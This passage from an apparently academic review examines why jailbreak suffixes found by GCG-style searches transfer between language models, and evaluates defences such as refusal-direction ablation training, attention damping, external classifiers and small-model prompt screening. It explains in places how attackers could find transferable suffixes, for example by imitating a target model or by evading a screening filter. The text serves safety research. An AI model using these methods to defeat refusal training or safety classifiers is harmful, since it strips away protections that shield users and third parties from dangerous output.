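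Zhao, Li and colleagues looked for features in suffixes that jailbreak a model. They fitted suffixes to harmful requests and responses, then added them to harmless requests. Some suffixes changed the responses in a consistent way. One made Llama 2 answer 79% of harmless requests in bullet points, perhaps because many of the harmful responses used for fitting were step-by-step instructions. Others produced repetition or programming code, but those were soft prompts.

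Zhao, Li and colleagues found no recognisable style for some suffixes, and they picked out the clear cases by hand. Their search also fitted suffixes to whole responses. This could give a suffix a style that ordinary GCG would not, because ordinary GCG fits suffixes only to a short compliant opening.

They also tried suffixes fitted only to harmless material. On Llama 2, a text suffix that produced poetry 88% of the time never led to a harmful answer, while one that produced numbered points led to harmful answers for 68% of harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, both suffixes often led to harmful answers. A strong effect on style is therefore not enough to overcome refusal on every model. They use "transferability" to mean success on new requests to the same model, so the experiments don't show whether two models respond to the same features. No one seems to have run the equivalent of the false-label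 experiment on jailbreak suffixes.

### Suffixes that fit the source too closely

Lin and colleagues attribute failed transfers to overfitting. They argue that a long suffix works through a delicate interaction among its tokens, which the search tunes to the source model's weights. In another model, the interaction breaks down and the harmful words in the request regain their influence.

To measure influence, they had each model complete a short sentence about the prompt's intent, then removed parts of the prompt and recorded how much the prediction changed. In their main example, the jailbreak worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat but failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The suffix had 63% of the total influence on the 7B model, and each word of the harmful request had 7% or 8%. On the 13B model, the suffix's share fell to 35%, and each word's share rose to between 12% and 14%.

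This comes closest to testing whether hijacking carries over to another model. The result is what we would expect if a suffix has to crowd out the request in the target model too. But it is a single example of a failed transfer, and a suffix's influence on a guess about intent is different from its dominance at the template tokens.

Lin and colleagues then swapped the two halves of the suffix, and its share of influence on the source model fell from 63% to 40%. They take this as a sign that the suffix depends on a particular token order. But many ordinary sentences would also depend on their word order. When they swapped the parts of a readable jailbreak written by another language model, its share also fell, from 67% to 49%.

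Across the full set of 520 requests, the pattern of influence changed about 40% more between source and target for GCG suffixes than for the readable jailbreaks. The readable ones also transferred more evenly, with success rates between 51% and 91% on all six targets. These results support the diagnosis of overfitting, but the two kinds of attack differ in many other ways, including length and meaning. The late fall in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw is better evidence, because it comes from following the same search over time.

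Overfitting can't be the whole explanation for failed transfer, however. Lin and colleagues' suffixes all came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, so any overfitting should have been the same for both targets, yet the suffixes failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat and appeared to succeed on Vicuna. Lin and colleagues attribute this to differences between the targets, but they didn't measure whether Vicuna is closer to the source. A suffix may also lose part of its effect on both targets but keep enough to work on the one that is easier to jailbreak. If half the effect remains, that is enough for a target that needs 40% of the original effect but not for one that needs 80%.

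Overfitting also doesn't explain why some suffixes do transfer, so another explanation is needed for those. It is compatible with shared geometry, because two models could be alike in most respects and still not share the particular quirks that a long search finds.

### Observations that would separate these explanations

A good test would be to train the same model twice, with the same data and safety training but different random starting weights. If suffixes found on one copy worked about as well on the other, shared data and training would be enough for transfer. If they failed even though both copies were easy to attack directly, the search must be exploiting features specific to one copy's weights. The two sizes of Llama 2 are a rough substitute for this test. Their results favour the second explanation, but the models also differ in size and in how well they resist attack.

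Testing whether imitation causes transfer requires two teachers. Researchers could train two students from the same base model, one on Claude's answers to harmless questions and the other on GPT's. If imitation causes transfer, each student's suffixes should work better on its own teacher than on the other teacher. If one student's suffixes work better than the other's on both teachers, that student is just a better source of suffixes.

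Researchers could test the hijacking explanation on existing open models. They could take suffixes from one model and measure their dominance in a second, using only prompts that the second model refuses so that the outcome is the same throughout. If the explanation is right, suffixes with higher dominance in the second model should succeed more often on other requests. If they don't succeed more often, crowding out the request doesn't determine whether a suffix transfers. If they do, researchers would still need to find out why some suffixes dominate both models, and whether cutting the same path in the second model also stops the transferred attack.

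If suffixes transfer by triggering shared features, the ones that transfer should also change both models' responses to harmless requests in similar ways, for instance by turning answers into lists. Suffixes that fail to transfer should do this less often. Suffixes overfitted to the source model might strongly change its responses to harmless requests, but those effects should mostly disappear in the target model. Also testing a shuffled copy of each suffix would show how much of the change comes from the individual tokens and how much from their order.

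The hardest question is whether geometry matters apart from whatever produced it. One approach would be to compare pairs in which one model imitates the other with pairs in which the two developed independently, choosing pairs whose representations are equally similar and whose targets are about equally hard to attack directly. If suffixes transferred equally well in both kinds of pair, representational similarity would capture the effect of training on transfer. If suffixes transferred better in the imitating pairs, imitation would have to work partly through something the similarity measure misses.

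## What does each explanation predict about safeguards?

Each explanation attributes transfer to a weakness that two models might share, so removing that weakness from a target model should stop some suffixes from transferring to it. Researchers have built defences against most of these weaknesses. Tests of these defences provide only indirect evidence about transfer, because many used suffixes optimised on the defended model or on an earlier version of it.

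### Transferred and direct attacks as tests

A developer can test a safeguard with suffixes made for other models or with suffixes optimised on the protected model itself. Testing with transferred suffixes shows how well the model resists an attacker who reuses strings found elsewhere, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other suffixes.

The first-order formula for image classifiers predicts that a defence which reduces the cosine between two models' gradients to zero will stop attacks from transferring between them but will not weaken direct attacks.

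The same gap appears with suffixes. In tests by Tan and colleagues, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B resisted nearly all suffixes transferred from Llama 2 7B and Vicuna but were much more vulnerable to direct attacks. A developer who tried only transferred suffixes would have thought the models almost immune.

Tests that reuse old suffixes have a similar problem. If researchers collect suffixes that work on a model, retrain the model to resist them, and try the same suffixes again, they are testing transfer from the old version to the new one. Tan and colleagues did not fine-tune their models for defense, yet suffixes from the parent models did much worse on the fine-tuned models than direct attacks did. Retraining of any kind may therefore be enough to break some old suffixes.

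*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) tested latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing while an adversary alters its activations. The trained model became more resistant to the removal of refusal directions, including directions computed from other models. But removing the model's own direction worked better on this model than on models trained in two other ways. The paper's explanation is that the training concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions, which made the model's own direction a more precise target. Suffixes may behave differently, since they can't change activations directly.

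A failed direct attack isn't conclusive either. Repeated GCG searches on one model can give very different results, so a suffix found on another model might work even when a few direct searches have failed. A convincing test would use both direct searches and transferred suffixes.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

If suffixes transfer by pushing the target against its refusal direction, a model that can refuse without that direction should resist them. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse without it in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*.

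They first checked whether attacks suppress the refusal direction. In three chat models, GCG and three other kinds of jailbreak all moved activations against it much more than chance would predict. The researchers then reset the activation's refusal component in successful attacks to its average for harmful requests with no attack. This stopped nearly all of the attacks. The result fits the refusal account, but adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so resetting the component might also stop an attack that works in some other way.

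For the defence, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They removed the refusal direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. Suppose a toy model represents a harmful request as (4, 2) and refuses because the first number is high. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 2), and the model can keep refusing only if it learns to use the second number. Training can change the refusal direction, so the researchers recomputed it every four steps.

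They seem to have run GCG afresh on each trained model, which makes this a direct test. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, along with those for two other kinds of training:

| Additional training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3 | 57.5 | 54.7 |
| Refusal training with altered token embeddings | 11.8 | 19.9 | 14.9 |
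| Refusal training with the refusal direction removed | 13.3 | 16.6 | 11.6 |

Ordinary refusal training alone was not enough to protect Mistral. It cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 41.1% to 13.5%, but GCG still worked 57.5% of the time. Removing the refusal direction during training greatly reduced GCG's success, but so did altering the token embeddings to favour a harmful response, which doesn't use that direction. The drop therefore can't show that suffixes work mainly through the refusal direction. The benefit may come from practising refusal under any well-chosen disturbance.

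The two methods differ more when an attacker removes the refusal direction. This attack worked 10% to 21% of the time on models trained without the direction, but 37% to 67% of the time on models trained with altered embeddings. So a model can resist suffixes fairly well and still depend heavily on one direction to refuse.

The defence reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.7 points. Mistral answered fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous (88.4%, down from 92.4%), but the other two models' rates barely changed.

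Some GCG suffixes still worked on the defended Llama model, often by making it respond in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction using harmless instructions very different from such text, and they recommend a more varied set. A direction estimated from one kind of text may miss part of what controls refusal in another.

A later method, DeepRefusal, removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, including during the response. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, report that it reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. They also trained the models to recover after starting a harmful response, so the gain can't all be credited to removing the direction. They kept using the direction computed before training because recomputing it gave unstable results. If an outdated direction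 works as well as a current one, the exact direction may not matter much.

Researchers could test the refusal account of transfer by fitting suffixes to one model and trying them on two versions of another, one with this training and one without. The account predicts that the training would help most against the suffixes that push the untrained version furthest from refusal. If the training helped equally against all suffixes, or helped no more than training with altered embeddings, the refusal direction would explain less about transfer.

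### Reducing the suffix's influence

According to the hijacking account, a suffix works by crowding out the request at the template tokens just before the response, so limiting how much any part of the user's message can contribute there should weaken the attack. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this without retraining the model.

Their method takes the contributions that attention carries from the user's message to the template tokens and reduces the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. For example, a contribution of (3, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.1). The method doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to a suffix, so it treats harmless and harmful prompts in the same way.

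Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on 1,500 prompts per model that combined harmful requests with existing GCG suffixes. These are the results in per cent, with AlpacaEval measuring the quality of ordinary responses:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 60.0 | 9.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
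| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 |

Damping the strongest contributions cut attack success by more than half on every model, while scores fell by about 1 to 2 points on AlpacaEval and at most 1 point on MMLU. The large drop fits the hijacking account, but strings found by a long search may stop working after almost any change to the model's computations. Damping an equal number of randomly chosen contributions would show how much of the benefit comes from targeting the strongest ones.

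All the suffixes came from searches on the undefended models. A search that took the damping into account might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker contributions. The experiment also doesn't show whether damping stops suffixes from other models. The hijacking account predicts that it would, because a transferred suffix has to crowd out the request in the target too. If damping stopped a model's own suffixes but not transferred ones, the two kinds would probably work in different ways.

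### Training models to have different gradients

The gradient account predicts that a model will resist transferred attacks if its gradients don't align with those of the source. Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained new networks to minimise

classification loss + λ × average cosine with the source's gradients,

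where λ sets how much the cosine matters. If the classification loss is 0.5 and λ is 1, the total is 0.8 when the cosine is 0.3 and 0.2 when it is −0.3. The training therefore favours gradients that point in opposite directions, not just ones at right angles.

The source model was a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 23.1% of the images altered to fool it, while a network of the same design trained to have misaligned gradients correctly classified 42.9%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of that training, because the images were made to attack the source model directly. A second ResNet-34 with ordinary training might also have scored above 23.1%.

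Images altered to fool four other networks give a fairer comparison, because both networks then face transferred attacks. The original ResNet-34 labelled 37% to 44% of these images correctly, and the network with misaligned gradients labelled 47% to 52% correctly. The training hadn't targeted these four networks, so the gain may partly reflect greater general robustness.

Operiano and colleagues also ran an automated search for network designs that were easier to misalign. The best one scored 54.1% on the images made for the ResNet-34. That figure may also be too high, because the search favoured designs that did well on transferred attacks, apparently using the same test images.

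An experiment with less training data gives the most striking support for the gradient account. A network trained for misalignment labelled 53.4% of normal images correctly, but 63.1% of images altered to fool the source. The first-order formula predicts this when the cosine is negative, because a change that raises the source's loss then lowers the target's, which helps the target choose the right label. Operiano and colleagues, who call the result counter-intuitive, saw it only with the smaller datasets.

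Misalignment does not remove the target's own gradient, and these tests did not include attacks optimised on the newly trained networks. The training could even make a network easier to attack directly. The formula is also less reliable where the slope of the loss surface changes quickly. *TRS* (2021), another defence for image classifiers, combines diverse gradients with smoother models.

None of these experiments involved a language model. To apply the idea to suffixes, a defender would first need a way to compare gradients between models with different embeddings, such as comparing the models' scores for the same token swaps. The defender would also have to guess which source models attackers might use. If gradient alignment causes suffixes to transfer, reducing the agreement between those scores should reduce transfer, even if direct attacks work as well as before. If transfer stayed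 the same, that would be evidence against the gradient explanation.

### Safeguards outside the model

If transfer comes from similar representations, keeping a model's weights private will protect it less as models' representations become more alike. An attacker could find suffixes on an open model that already resembles the target, or make one more similar by training it on the target's harmless responses. Angell and colleagues argue that strengthening the safeguards in a model's weights can't solve this problem, and that developers should put more effort into external classifiers.

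An external classifier is a separate program that checks the user's prompt, the model's response or both. Angell and colleagues give the example of constitutional classifiers, which apply a written set of rules. They make three arguments for using classifiers. A classifier only has to judge harm, whereas a chat model has to balance being helpful against being harmless as it writes. Checking a finished response can be easier than producing a safe one. And developers can inspect, adjust or replace a classifier without retraining the chat model.

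These are reasonable arguments for adding a classifier, but the experiments don't rule out training the model itself to resist attacks. Imitating a target helps an attacker find suffixes only if some suffixes work on the target. The targets in the distillation experiments were ordinary chat models that hadn't been trained to refuse under attack. Repeating the experiments with an adversarially trained target would show whether an imitator still produces suffixes that work on it.

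A classifier may also share the chat model's weaknesses, since developers often build classifiers by fine-tuning a language model. Llama Guard 2, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Suppose an attack gets past the chat model 20% of the time and past the classifier 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past both 2% of the time. If every prompt that gets past the classifier also gets past the chat model, the attack gets past both 10% of the time, five times as often.

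If similar representations are enough for a suffix to transfer, a classifier from the same family as the chat model should miss more of the suffixes that work on that model. Tan and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because some suffixes that worked on the parent models also worked on their fine-tuned versions, although those versions were still chat assistants, not classifiers. The hijacking account predicts a shared weakness only if the suffix also dominates the tokens from which the classifier makes its decision.

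The refusal account is more encouraging. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that suffixes suppress refusal but leave a model's internal representation of harmfulness mostly intact. A classifier built on the same model could use that representation to flag the prompt. The classifier would also use a different template and choose from different answers, so a suffix that makes a chat model start with a compliant phrase might not make the classifier answer "safe".

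A classifier that takes only the response as input should be even less exposed to inherited weaknesses, because it never processes the suffix. Many classifiers also take the prompt, since a response can be hard to judge without it. Removing suffix-like text from the prompt first would help, but the classifier would then depend on how well another program recognised that text.

A direct test would compare two classifiers that are equally good at catching plain harmful requests, one from the chat model's family and one from a different family. If the related classifier missed more of the suffixes that fooled the chat model, and this difference disappeared for suffixes that fooled an unrelated model, that would be good evidence that the chat model and the related classifier share a weakness.

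### Screening prompts with a small model

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that relies on transfer. It sends each prompt to a very small model before the main one. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on the small one, the small model's responses should reveal it.

The small model writes 20 draft responses that the user never sees, and Llama Guard 2 judges each draft together with the prompt. In the main tests, the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts (at least 4 of 20) are unsafe. It can therefore catch a jailbreak that transfers to the small model only some of the time.

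Cai and colleagues tested this on attacks optimised for Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium. Screening with the small model OPT-125M reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by 57% for GCG and 7.7% for AutoDAN, compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. AutoDAN is a search that evolves more readable prompts. It is unclear from the paper whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. Both screening methods classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

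Screening also took only 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, while waiting for the main model's full response and then checking it could take over five minutes. On average, screening missed fewer attacks than the slower method, but the difference varied widely between attacks and models.

The results suggest a useful filter, but they are weak evidence that the small models shared the large models' vulnerability to suffixes. The harmless prompts were ordinary questions, and Cai and colleagues did not include harmful requests without a jailbreak, so they can't separate the effect of the suffix from that of the request. A tiny model with little or no safety training might respond unsafely to a harmful request with or without a suffix.

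Two details make this more likely. GCG attacks transferred to the small models at a high rate throughout the search, with no consistent rise, even though the search was changing the suffix. And some unsafe drafts were hardly jailbreaks in the usual sense. In one printed example, the prompt is a request for help with a bot that spreads hate speech, and the excerpt from OPT-125M's response is only speculation about how often the bot would try to kill the speaker.

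Similarity to the large model may therefore matter less than how readily the small model reacts to harmful requests. Running the same requests without suffixes would test this. If the small model produced just as many unsafe drafts, the filter would be detecting harmful requests, which is still useful but doesn't depend on transfer. If the suffixes greatly increased the number of unsafe drafts, the two models would share some response to them.

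The distinction also affects how well the filter would work against an attacker who knows about it. Cai and colleagues did not test suffixes designed to work on the main model but not on the small one, though they expect such suffixes to be hard to find because the models use different tokenizers. That is only partly reassuring, since suffixes often fail to transfer even when nobody is trying to prevent it. If the filter depends on transfer, it is most likely to miss those suffixes. If it mainly detects the harmful request, an attacker would also have to hide the request from the small model.
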